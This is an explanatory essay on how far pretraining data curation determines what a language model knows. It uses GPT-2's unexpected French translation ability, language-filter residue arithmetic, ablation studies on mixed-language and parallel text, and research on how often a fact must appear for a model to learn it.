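# How far data curation determines what a language model can do or know

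## How training text becomes knowledge, and the case of GPT-2's French

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text that people have already written. The text it first learns from, its pretraining corpus, usually comes from the web, books and other archives. In data curation, developers choose the sources, filter out unwanted material, and give some kinds of text more weight than others. They mostly curate for quality, but some also filter out a whole subject, expecting that the model will not know what it has never read. Yet models have learned things that nobody meant to teach them, and GPT-2's French is a well-known early case.

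In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (also called weights, the numbers adjusted during training). Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, reported that they had deliberately removed non-English web pages from its training text but tested it on translation anyway. Their prompt, the text the model is given to continue, contained pairs of English and French sentences, each pair joined by an equals sign, followed by a new sentence and another equals sign. They took the first sentence GPT-2 produced as its translation. It scored 5 from English into French and 11.5 from French into English on BLEU, a measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100.

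Those scores are low, but the team had expected lower ones and called the result surprising. A language detector run over the 40 gigabytes of training text found only about 10 megabytes of French. That is one part in 4,000, and about 500 times less French than earlier work on translation without parallel text (text paired with its translation) had commonly used. It is still a lot of French by human standards, more than a million and a half words at six bytes a word.

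### From web pages to a trained model

OpenAI called the corpus WebText. To get pages that somebody had found worth reading, the team collected links posted on the forum site Reddit that had received at least 3 "karma", Reddit's measure of approval from other users. That gave 45 million links, which yielded slightly over 8 million documents after the team removed duplicates and cleaned up the rest. The team also removed every Wikipedia article, because many test sets draw on Wikipedia and the overlap would have made the results harder to interpret.

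A model reads such a corpus as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, built up from single bytes, so it can read and write any string, including accented French. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did. The probability of a text s₁ … sₙ is the product p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁), and pretraining raises this product across the whole corpus.

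This procedure has no explicit translation task, so the model learns to translate from examples in the text. One WebText page quotes a man saying "Je ne suis pas un imbecile", followed by the English in brackets. A model with a little French will give the bracketed words a higher probability than a model with none, so the adjustments that reduce the error there also push the model towards translating. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn many tasks this way, because doing the task helps to predict the text. They printed six such passages from WebText but did not report how much of the 10 megabytes was parallel text. All six are mainly in English, and a filter that removes non-English pages would not be expected to remove an English page for containing a French sentence.

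A filter's recall is the share of the unwanted text that it catches, and its precision is the share of what it removes that was unwanted. Even an excellent filter can leave a lot of unwanted text, called the residue, in a large corpus. If a web scrape holds 1 gigabyte of French and the filter catches 99 per cent of it, the residue is 10 megabytes, about what OpenAI's detector found. The real recall of OpenAI's filter is unknown because the team did not report how much French the scrape originally held.

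Precision is easier to check, because it only takes reading a sample of what the filter flagged. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, did this for several corpora, including OpenWebText, a public re-creation of WebText. Of 200 OpenWebText lines that a classifier had flagged as non-English, 182 contained another language, a precision of 91 per cent. On the Stories corpus, the same classifier was wrong about 77 of 200 flagged lines, many of them scraps of English dialogue. The classifier gives each line a confidence score, and Blevins and Zettlemoyer set the threshold at 0.6. As with any classifier used as a filter, a lower threshold would have caught more foreign text but mislabelled more English.

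After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the public announcement of GPT-2, gives the example of fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, after which a user could ask for a review with a given star rating and product category. GPT-2 was not fine-tuned for French, so any ability it had in French came from pretraining or from the prompt.

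### What the translation scores measure

BLEU compares a machine's translation with a reference translation by a person. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share of the machine's sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies by a penalty if the translation is shorter than the reference:

BLEU = 100 × penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

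The method has known weaknesses. Leaving out the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but lowers the score only slightly, according to Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric*. BLEU also penalizes errors heavily in languages whose words change form. If the reference is "nous parlons français" and the machine produces "nous parlions français", one extra letter puts the verb in the wrong tense, and neither two-word sequence matches.

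Maja Popović introduced chrF in 2015 with this problem in mind. It applies the same idea to sequences of characters. The score combines the share of the translation's sequences that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation. If one has "parlons" and the other has "parlions", the translation gets credit for the sequences the two words share. According to Machine Translate, a reference site on the subject, chrF agrees well with human judgements, both for whole systems and for single segments of text.

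Google Cloud's rough guide to BLEU classes scores under 10 as almost useless and scores from 10 to 19 as hard to get the gist of. By that guide, GPT-2 translated French too poorly to help a traveller. Translating into French, it scored slightly worse than an earlier method that replaced each word using an automatically built dictionary. Translating into English, it beat several earlier systems that had learned without parallel text, though the best of those systems scored 33.5. Even this limited ability needs explaining, because OpenAI had tried to keep French out of GPT-2's training data.

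### Facts, skills and what the prompt supplies

"Knowing French" covers several things, and data curation affects them differently. Some of it consists of facts. When Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on trivia, one question was what "shalom" means in English, and GPT-2 produced "peace" with a probability of 64 per cent. Such a fact may appear in only a handful of sentences in the corpus, and a model may easily lack it. GPT-2 answered 4.1 per cent of the trivia questions correctly. The smallest of the four models trained on the same corpus answered no more than 1 per cent correctly, so how much a model retains does not depend on the text alone.

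A skill works on inputs that were not in the training data. Translating a new sentence depends on the meanings of many words, as well as word order and agreement. No single document contains all of that, so removing one does little harm to the skill.

A model can also use information supplied in the prompt. Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 a passage, a conversation about the passage and a question, and it scored 55 on F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer on which people score 89. In this test the information is in the prompt, and only the ability to read comes from training. If a developer removed every page about a town from the training text, a user could still paste in a page about the town and ask questions.

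In-context learning takes this a step further: the model does a new task from examples or explanations in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Writers use the term loosely. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, points out that the OpenAI researchers behind GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, did not require that the task be new to the model. But where the ability was there already, the better word is elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do, by prompting or by light further training. GPT-2 offers a clean case. When Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:", the tag that web users put before a summary, to the end of a news article, the model's average score for summarising rose from 15.0 to 21.4. Those few characters explain nothing about how to summarise. (The summaries were poor all the same: three sentences picked at random from the article scored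 21.0.)

### Four explanations of the French

Two of the possible explanations are about where GPT-2's French came from, and two are about what the example pairs did. One explanation from each group can be true at the same time.

The simplest explanation is that GPT-2 learned French from the French text that the filter missed. If so, models should score higher in languages that have more leftover text, and a model trained without that text should lack the ability. Blevins and Zettlemoyer defend this view for English-language models in general, because they found foreign text in every corpus they examined. Training the model again on the same corpus without the French would settle the question for GPT-2. Radford and colleagues measured how much French remained but reported no such run. Three years later, Blevins and Zettlemoyer listed retraining on text verified to be entirely English as the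 obvious next step, but doubted that anyone could verify a corpus that large.

The ability might also be transfer from text on other subjects. English took thousands of words from French, and the two languages share an alphabet, much punctuation and most of the things people write about. If transfer is the explanation, some ability should survive even a perfect filter, more English text should improve a model's French, and languages close to English should do better than remote ones when the filter leaves the same amount of each. The gap between GPT-2's two scores fits a mixture of transfer and French text that the filter missed. GPT-2 scored higher when translating into English, and Radford and colleagues explained that it needed to recognise some French words but could draw on 40 gigabytes of English for the rest, whereas translating into French requires a model to produce French. A stricter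 test of transfer needs a model whose corpus could not have contained the subject. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes such a model, built from text published before 1931.

The knowledge may have been in the weights all along, and the examples in the prompt may only have brought it out. If so, rewording the prompt should change the score a great deal, even if the new wording teaches no French. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, found this in GPT-3. With OpenAI's prompt format and no examples, a mid-sized version scored 18.7 BLEU from French into English, and ten examples raised that to 27.9. A bare prompt, with "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it, scored 33.3 with no examples. Adding one example to the bare prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part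 of a continuing story. On a smaller version, the bare prompt scored 23.5, slightly below the 25.1 reached with ten examples in OpenAI's format. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples mostly help a model locate a task it has already learned.

Their evidence applies only partly to GPT-2. They tested a single language pair, and GPT-3 was trained on far more non-English text than GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that 7 per cent of the model's training text by word count was in languages other than English. Still, if GPT-2 resembled GPT-3 in this respect, its published scores understate how much French it knew.

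The last and weakest of the four possibilities is that GPT-2 learned its French from the prompt. If so, more examples should improve its translations, and it should handle an invented language about as well as French given equally good examples. But GPT-2 could take in at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far too few to hold the vocabulary of a test set. In an illustration from the GPT-3 paper, the prompt translates "sea otter" as "loutre de mer" and "peppermint" as "menthe poivrée", then gives "cheese" to translate. A model couldn't learn the word "fromage" from those examples. Radford and colleagues described their own example pairs as a way to help GPT-2 infer which task they wanted.

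That leaves the training text as the source, most probably the French that the filter missed. The link between a word and its meaning is largely arbitrary, so a model usually can't learn a word that never appears in its training text. The 2019 figures don't show how much the English text also contributed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), co-written by Alec Radford, the first author of the GPT-2 paper, cites the episode as one reason for filtering out single tokens instead of whole documents.

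### Two positions on what the data decides

Some researchers argue that a model is, for practical purposes, its dataset. James Betker made this case in a blog post from his time at OpenAI, *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023). He reported that models of quite different design ended up behaving the same way when given the same data, enough weights and enough training. He wrote of a model's behaviour: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." His evidence is informal. He offers impressions from many training runs but no figures, and his concrete examples are mostly image generators. But researchers who filter data work from a similar premise, and Rathi and Radford write that capabilities "directly distill their training corpora".

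Others stress how far models generalise beyond what a curator selected. Radford and colleagues concluded in the GPT-2 paper that such models "begin to learn how to perform a surprising amount of tasks" without explicit supervision. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) warns that even in a censored corpus, "implicit information can remain scattered across various training documents". In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, only on distances and directions between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. The model could then name the country that City 50337 was in and a common food there. However, GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris from pretraining, and the researchers found this kind of inference unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

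The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Betker's claim that the data determines the result, whatever the model's design, can be true even if the data implies a great deal that no document in it states. The disagreement is over whether a developer can tell, by inspecting a corpus, what a model will learn from it. The distance records never name the city, so a filter that searched them for "Paris" would have removed nothing.

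## Foreign-language text that filters miss, and what it teaches

In the early 2020s several papers reported that models trained on English could do tasks in languages that were apparently absent from their training data. Blevins and Zettlemoyer checked whether such data did contain other languages. They ran a language classifier on every line of five corpora that developers used as English text, and on a 14 per cent sample of a sixth. They found other languages in all six, and estimated the amount at between 300,000 and 406 million tokens per corpus. The web crawls had more foreign text than Wikipedia and two collections of books and stories. One of those crawls was C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus whose makers had already used a classifier to remove non-English pages.

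Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested three families of models trained on such corpora, BERT, RoBERTa and T5, in more than 50 languages. Unlike GPT-2, these models learn by filling in words blanked out of a text. One test was to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. RoBERTa did much better at this than T5, even though T5's corpus held more non-English text in total. Such text made up 0.78 per cent of RoBERTa's training data and 0.22 per cent of T5's. The two models also differed in vocabulary. T5's lacks many non-Latin characters and replaces them with a placeholder, so some of the non-English text in its corpus could teach it very little.

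RoBERTa also tended to perform better in languages with more text in its training data. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the languages in exactly the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The rank correlation between the amount of text and labelling accuracy was 0.59 for the smaller version of RoBERTa and 0.67 for the larger. For success at predicting text, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.69. The correlation with the amount of text was weaker for BERT (0.26 to 0.37) and weakest for T5 (0.13, or 0.31 after a correction for languages in other scripts). Blevins and Zettlemoyer also measured how much each language's grammar differs from English grammar. This difference mattered less than the amount of text for RoBERTa, but the two mattered about equally for BERT's labelling.

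A year later Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for translations in the training corpus of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM translated well, although nobody had deliberately put translation examples into its corpus of 780 billion tokens, which was multilingual by design. Briakou and colleagues split the corpus into instances of up to 2,048 tokens, each a document or part of one, and tagged the language of every token. They found English alongside another language in 1.4 per cent of instances. To find translations, they used a separate model to turn sentences into vectors, and counted two sentences as a pair if their vectors were close enough. This gave over 30 million pairs across 44 languages, in 0.34 per cent of instances. Even the rarest of the 44 languages had thousands of pairs.

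The pairs were good enough that a conventional translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French–English ones scored 37.3 BLEU, against 38.1 for the same system trained on as many pairs from a standard translation dataset. Briakou and colleagues also read 100 of the instances tagged as English and French. In 20, the French and English were translations of each other, and in another 20 they were related more loosely, for example as a summary. Names and bibliography entries accounted for 21, and people switching languages in conversation for 10. Another 24 had unrelated French and English text on the same page, and the remaining 5 were detection errors.

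They also found that the number of instances with translations in a language correlated strongly (0.94) with the number written wholly in that language. This makes the RoBERTa correlations harder to interpret. A language with a lot of leftover text probably has a lot of leftover translations too, so a correlation with the total doesn't show which of them the model learned from.

### Why filters leave text behind

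A language filter usually judges a whole page. For *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, the developers scored each web page for English and kept every page that scored at least 0.5. This removed 61.7 per cent of the data by size. Pages that are mainly English but contain some French, like those in WebText, can still pass such a test.

Judging line by line catches more foreign-language text but gives the classifier less text to judge from. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used language classifiers on 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, which volunteers had labelled by hand. They dropped lines of fewer than 10 characters because identifying the language of such a short string was often meaningless. The human labels were also sometimes wrong on website boilerplate. Volunteers had marked the English words "Post a Comment"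 as Indonesian, Vietnamese and Swahili, presumably by highlighting a whole page at once. The best classifier had an F1 score, which here combines precision and recall, of 79 out of 100 across the languages it supports. A classifier called GlotLID scored 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web lines.

Most of the languages in that test are much rarer online than French, for which classifiers do better. But Ortiz Suarez and colleagues took their test lines from pages that existing classifiers had already picked out. The test left out text that every classifier misses, so recall on the open web could be lower than these scores suggest.

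How much a filter leaves behind is a simple multiplication:

residue = corpus size × share of unwanted text × (1 − recall)

If 0.1 per cent of a trillion-token corpus is in an unwanted language, the unwanted text comes to a billion tokens. A filter with 99 per cent recall would miss 10 million of them, as much text as several dozen long novels. A person reading random samples of the corpus would be unlikely to notice this text, because it makes up only one token in every 100,000. Cutting the residue to 1 million tokens would require 99.9 per cent recall. If the corpus grew tenfold and the filter stayed the same, the residue would grow tenfold too. The same arithmetic applies to filters for other kinds of text, such as one meant to keep modern pages out of the training data for a model of the past.

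The formula treats recall as one number, but a filter's recall differs between kinds of page. As an invented example, suppose that 90 per cent of the billion unwanted tokens are on pages entirely in the foreign language, where the filter catches 99.9 per cent of them. The other 10 per cent are in passages on mainly English pages, where it catches half. The filter then misses 0.9 million tokens on the foreign-language pages and 50 million on the mainly English ones. Nearly all the foreign text that gets through has English around it, which is where translations are likely to be.

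Blevins and Zettlemoyer's hand count does not clearly support this account. Of the 182 OpenWebText lines that actually contained another language, 175 were entirely in that language and only 2 contained a translation. But they classified each line separately, so a French line with its English translation below it would count as entirely French.

### How little text has an effect

Ten million tokens is a tiny part of a trillion, and even much smaller amounts can change a model. In *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small model with 124 million parameters on Dutch alone for the first half of its training, then on an equal mix of Dutch and English. They tested it for structural priming, a tendency psychologists have found in people to reuse a sentence structure they have just heard. English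 and Dutch each have two ways to describe a gift, as in "the chef gives a hat to the swimmer" and "the chef gives the swimmer a hat". The team gave the model a Dutch sentence of one type and measured how it divided its probability between the two English versions. If the Dutch sentence makes the matching English structure more probable, the model must represent something about grammar that the two languages share.

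The shift became statistically significant after 120 training steps with English, or 983,040 English tokens. A slight tendency in the same direction appeared before the researchers deliberately added English, and they suspected that some had slipped into the Dutch corpus. If so, the model had trained on more English than this count includes.

The figure was somewhat higher in a larger follow-up. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, trained 16 models on English paired with Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. In the English–Dutch model whose early training they describe most closely, the effect was stable from about 4.9 million tokens of the second language. The effect was less robust for Polish and Greek, which are less like English. The figures from both studies are still below the 10 million tokens in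 the worked example.

This comparison overstates what the residue can teach, though. The new language made up half of the 2023 model's training data at that stage, while the residue in the example is spread through a corpus 100,000 times its size. Priming also measures a small shift in grammar, which a model could show without knowing the word for "cheese".

Translation appears to need much more than this, at least in small models. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens. One training corpus was mainly English, with no parallel text deliberately included; 0.19 per cent of it was Indonesian and 0.12 per cent Chinese. If those shares are by token, the model was trained on about 300 million tokens of Indonesian and 200 million of Chinese. With no examples in the prompt, it scored between 0.8 and 2.5 BLEU when translating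 between English and these languages, too low to count as translation. Adding five examples did not help. GPT-2 was trained on far less French and did better, so the amount of leftover text predicts translation ability poorly by itself.

### Removing the mixed pages

The best evidence on which text a model learns from comes from an ablation, in which researchers train the same model with and without one part of its data. For *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) built three corpora, each pairing 60 billion tokens of English with 60 billion of German, Spanish or French. They then removed the documents that mixed the two languages.

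They found these documents in two steps. First a classifier scored each sentence for the two languages, and the team averaged the scores over the document, weighting longer sentences more. This gave a share for each language, p and 1 − p, from which they computed the entropy:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log (1 − p)

Entropy is zero for a document in one language and highest for an even mix. About 5 per cent of the corpus scored above the threshold of 0.1. A large language model then checked those documents, confirmed that about 2 per cent of the corpus was truly bilingual, and sorted the bilingual documents into three groups. Parallel documents, which contain the same content in both languages, made up 14 per cent of the bilingual text. In the French corpus, many came from theses with abstracts in both languages, online dictionaries and Airbnb listings. Code-switching documents, which contain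 related content in both languages but no translations, made up 72 per cent, and many came from Pinterest and web forums. The last 14 per cent was unrelated text, such as a French notice about Flash Player at the foot of an English article.

For each language pair, Shao and colleagues trained four models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch: one on everything, one without the mixed documents, and two more with only the parallel or only the code-switching documents put back. Each model read 143 billion tokens. All the translation tests gave five examples in the prompt. These are the BLEU scores:

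| Direction | All text | Mixed documents removed | Parallel text returned | Code-switching text returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
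| Average as published | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

Removing 2 per cent of the documents cut the average from 22.3 to 9.8. Returning only the parallel documents, about 3 in every 1,000 documents in the corpus, brought it back to 20.2. (The last three published averages are slightly lower than the rows above them imply. Averaging the rows gives 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8, which leaves the main result as it was.)

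Adding code-switching text back changed nothing for German but added between 3 and 8 points in the other two languages, so Shao and colleagues' conclusion that it contributes "very little" seems too strong. Their code-switching group includes articles with foreign terms and quotations, and writers who quote a foreign phrase often explain it. Adding this text back may therefore have restored some translations too, although the paper doesn't test this.

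Scores on the other tests changed much less. When the passage was in one language and the question and answer were in the other, the share of exactly right answers fell from 30.4 to 27.5 per cent. On a test where the model only had to find the answer in the passage, the score rose from 21.7 to 23.2. On tests of understanding and reasoning, most scores rose or fell by less than two points, and the largest changes were about five points in each direction.

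This stability is weaker evidence than it looks. The understanding and reasoning scores are each for a single language, and a model trained on nearly 60 billion tokens of German hardly needs mixed pages to answer a German question. Some of the tests were also too hard for models of this size. On the German version of ARC, a set of science questions with mostly four options, all four models scored between 22.9 and 25.2 per cent, about what guessing would give, so the test could not have revealed a loss. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, is more informative because the models scored well above chance, and removing the mixed documents made no difference there. The main evidence for stability comes from the question-answering tests, which do cross between languages and showed little or no loss.

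Shao and colleagues removed only documents that mixed languages. Their models had all still read tens of billions of tokens of German, Spanish or French, so the experiment measures how a model links two languages it already knows, whereas a developer who filters out French wants a model that doesn't know French. Even the parallel text they put back, at roughly 0.3 per cent of a 120-billion-token corpus, would be hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than the 10 million in the worked example. The filter also missed some foreign phrases, because it kept pages with an entropy below 0.1, the level at which only 1 or 2 per cent of a page is in the second language, depending on the base of the logarithm. These phrases may explain part of the 9.8 BLEU that remained.

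### Why translation suffered most

Shao and colleagues sampled 1,000 attempts to translate from English into German and found two separate failures. The model trained on everything answered in German 87 per cent of the time, and the model trained without mixed documents only 44 per cent. Otherwise, the second model mostly repeated the English, even with five examples in the prompt, so part of the loss came from not translating at all. But its translations were also worse, scoring 7.7 BLEU when the researchers counted only the answers in German, against 17.4 for the model trained on everything.

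The German answers kept the gist of a sentence but lost its details. The answer for "The students should receive a grant immediately" left out "immediately". In another, a man's "kids" became his "Familie" (family).

Shao and colleagues attribute this to the model having matched the two languages sentence by sentence but not word by word. A model represents each word or sentence as a vector, a long list of numbers. For 3,000 pairs of translated sentences, they checked how often a sentence's nearest vector in the other language belonged to its translation. In a middle layer, this was 93.7 per cent for the model trained on everything and 92.5 per cent for the one trained without mixed documents. For 2,000 pairs of single words, the figure fell from 68.7 to 55.1 per cent. In an earlier layer, the word figure fell from 40.7 to 19.7 per cent, while the sentence figure fell by less than five points.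 A model may need only the gist of a German passage to answer a question about it, but it needs to match individual words to translate it.

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) found that models trained separately on different languages can arrange sentences in similar ways, even with no translations to link them. The team took small models that had each learned a single language from its own corpus, and compared how pairs of models arranged the same sentences, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. Over 36 language pairs, the average was 0.78 for sentences matched with their translations and 0.17 when the team shuffled the pairing. For individual words, the matched score was only 0.38. English contamination is unlikely to be the cause, because an audit found at most 0.1 per cent English in the non-English corpora. People write about much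 the same world in every language, and that seems to be enough to give the sentences a similar arrangement. However, the arrangements were not already aligned, and the team had to use translated sentences to find the rotation that lays one model's arrangement on top of another's.

Qorib and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by adding the same 4.5 billion tokens of parallel text to the training data of two models and changing only where the sentences went. In the first model's corpus, each sentence stood next to its translation, and in the second's, it stood next to a random English sentence. The first model scored 22.0 BLEU from English into Indonesian and 27.5 in the other direction, while the second scored 2.0 and 14.7. They ran each setting only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. A model trained without deliberately added parallel text also translated a word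 correctly more often if the word had appeared within 2,048 tokens of its translation somewhere in the corpus.

Two papers on code-switching seem to disagree with Shao and colleagues. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) calls code-switching key to multilingual ability. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that it made small models align English, Dutch and Chinese more closely, and that the effect lasted through later training on text in one language at a time. But much of this code-switched text was synthetic. Rooryck and colleagues used a language model to insert words and sentences in a second language into existing documents. If an inserted word means the same as the word it replaces, it is effectively a translation, which a forum thread in two languages seldom offers. On that reading, the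 three papers agree that word-level links between languages matter but use different names for the text that supplies them.

*How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) supports the distinction between translation and understanding. In its experiments, placing each document next to its translation throughout pretraining did not consistently improve general understanding. Adding a stage of ordinary training afterward improved both understanding and translation.

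### What happens in larger models

All of these ablations used models with under 2 billion parameters. Briakou and colleagues ran theirs at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion, each on about 105 billion tokens sampled from PaLM's corpus. Text with translation pairs made up 0.5 per cent of the sample. They first replaced it with other bilingual text, then replaced all the bilingual text with text in single foreign languages, and finally replaced everything foreign with English. These are the average BLEU scores from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt:

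| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translation pairs | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the translation pairs lowered the smaller model's score by 7.4 points, more than half, and the larger model's by 1.8 points. With five examples in the prompt, the drops were 5.9 and 3.0 points. Briakou and colleagues put the typical drop at the larger size at 2 to 3 points. The smaller model's result agrees well with that of Shao and colleagues, whose models were about the same size. If the trend continues, removing translations would make little difference to the models people use today, which are far larger than 8 billion parameters.

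Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the change has at least three possible interpretations. One is that larger models may be better at linking languages without translations. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) gives some support for this. Its experiments fine-tuned already multilingual models on Xhosa, a language of southern Africa, and text in Xhosa alone improved translation most of the way that parallel text did. However, those models had already learned from any translations in their pretraining data, so the result is better evidence about improving a link between languages than about forming one.

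Alternatively, larger models may learn more from the translations that the detector missed, because they may need fewer encounters with a word to learn it. Briakou and colleagues say they removed most but not all of each kind of text, and their method couldn't find translations shorter than a sentence. The translation group came to about 550 million tokens, so if the detector had caught 90 per cent of such text, about 60 million tokens would have remained.

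The size of the drop may also depend on the amount of training. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, which Briakou and colleagues think was too little for the larger one. Nobody knows whether more text would have widened or closed the gap.

The first two readings lead to different advice for developers. If larger models learn from missed translations, a filter with higher recall should restore the effect. If larger models link the languages without translations, no filter aimed at translations will restore it, and the developer has to remove the language itself. Training several models of the same size on corpora with different amounts of leftover translation would help distinguish the two.

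The experiment in the last row of the table is the closest of these to what OpenAI did with GPT-2. The larger model had no foreign text except what the language tagger had missed, and it still scored 17.3. The ability was limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the missed text, from similarities between languages that share a script, or from both.

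Shared spelling does help a model start learning to translate. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters on single words at 200 points during its training on nine languages. The model first learned to copy, which gives the right answer for a word like "incorrectamente", which is the same in Spanish and Portuguese, but the wrong one for German "irrtümlich" (mistaken), which the model turned into French "irréparable". It learned word pairs that share tokens earlier than pairs that don't, and first translated pairs with nothing in common correctly only after about 11 billion tokens of training.

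Like GPT-2, the larger English-only model was weaker when translating out of English. When Briakou and colleagues asked it to translate into the same four languages, with five examples, it scored 25.8 chrF, compared with 47.7 for the same-sized model trained on everything.

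## How much text a fact or a language needs

A small amount of French left in the training data can teach a model a good deal of the language because the same regularities recur in almost every sentence. For example, French puts an article before most nouns, and a single page shows this dozens of times. But a model can learn a particular fact only from text that mentions it. If only one page gives the year a bridge opened, a million other pages of French won't help the model learn that year.

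Vocabulary falls somewhere in between. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If 10 million words remained, 50,000 of them different, the most common word would occur about 880,000 times, the 1,000th about 880 times and the 10,000th about 88 times. The training text would contain every common construction very often, but most of the 50,000 words fewer than 100 times each.

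A language also overlaps with others the model is learning. English text already teaches a model what questions look like and what people tend to write about, which is probably why the Dutch model in the priming study needed only about a million tokens of English to show an effect. Other text helps much less with isolated facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of a founding year. General knowledge may narrow it to about 500 possibilities, but the model still has to store about 9 bits of information to pick out the right one.

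### Counting a fact's mentions

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's knowledge of a fact depends on the number of training documents about it. They used software to identify the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that named both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55 per cent when there were about 10,000.

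The counts are rough. Of the 300 documents the team read, only 33 per cent contained enough to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. People who could see the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder.

To test for a causal link, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained it again without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, 100 from each frequency band. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, which both models mostly got wrong. Removing the documents took out about 30 per cent of C4. Many of them must have mentioned both names without stating the fact, so a curator who used this method to remove a well-known fact would also lose a lot of other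 text.

### Text a model can recite but not use

Repetition is hard to study in web text because the same fact appears in many forms that nobody controls. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) instead invented 100,000 people and wrote each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models on the biographies alone, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked them about the other half.

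With one biography per person, the model could complete the biographies almost perfectly but answered 9.7 per cent of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6 per cent correctly.

Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to whether the model had linked each detail to the person's name. If the sentences always come in the same order, a model can predict the employer from the birth date, birthplace and university before it, without linking it to the name. They trained a simple classifier to read the employer from the model's internal state. For the model trained on sentences in a fixed order, the classifier's accuracy stayed at about 2 per cent until just before the employer appeared in the text. For the model trained on shuffled versions, it was close to 100 per cent before the text had given any of the six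 details.

The failure depends on what else is in the corpus. When the pretraining text also contained questions and answers about half of the people, the model answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the rest, even though it had seen only one biography of each. The web contains many questions and answers, so a model trained on it may score higher than 9.7 per cent. Still, if a filter misses a passage that appears in identical wording on many sites, the model could learn to recite the passage but be unable to answer questions about it. A developer who tested the model only with questions would wrongly conclude that the filter had worked.

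### How much a model can store

In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much information such models store. Each person's details come to 47.6 bits. The birth date, for example, accounts for 16 of those bits because it is one of 67,200 possibilities. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, while those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store the details of about 4 million people, not counting their names.

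That is the capacity when the corpus contains nothing else. Allen-Zhu and Li then filled seven-eighths of the training text with "junk" biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored up to 20 times less useful information than it did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, it still stored 1.3 times less than it did with 100 exposures and no junk. When the other seven-eighths instead repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people, there was no loss.

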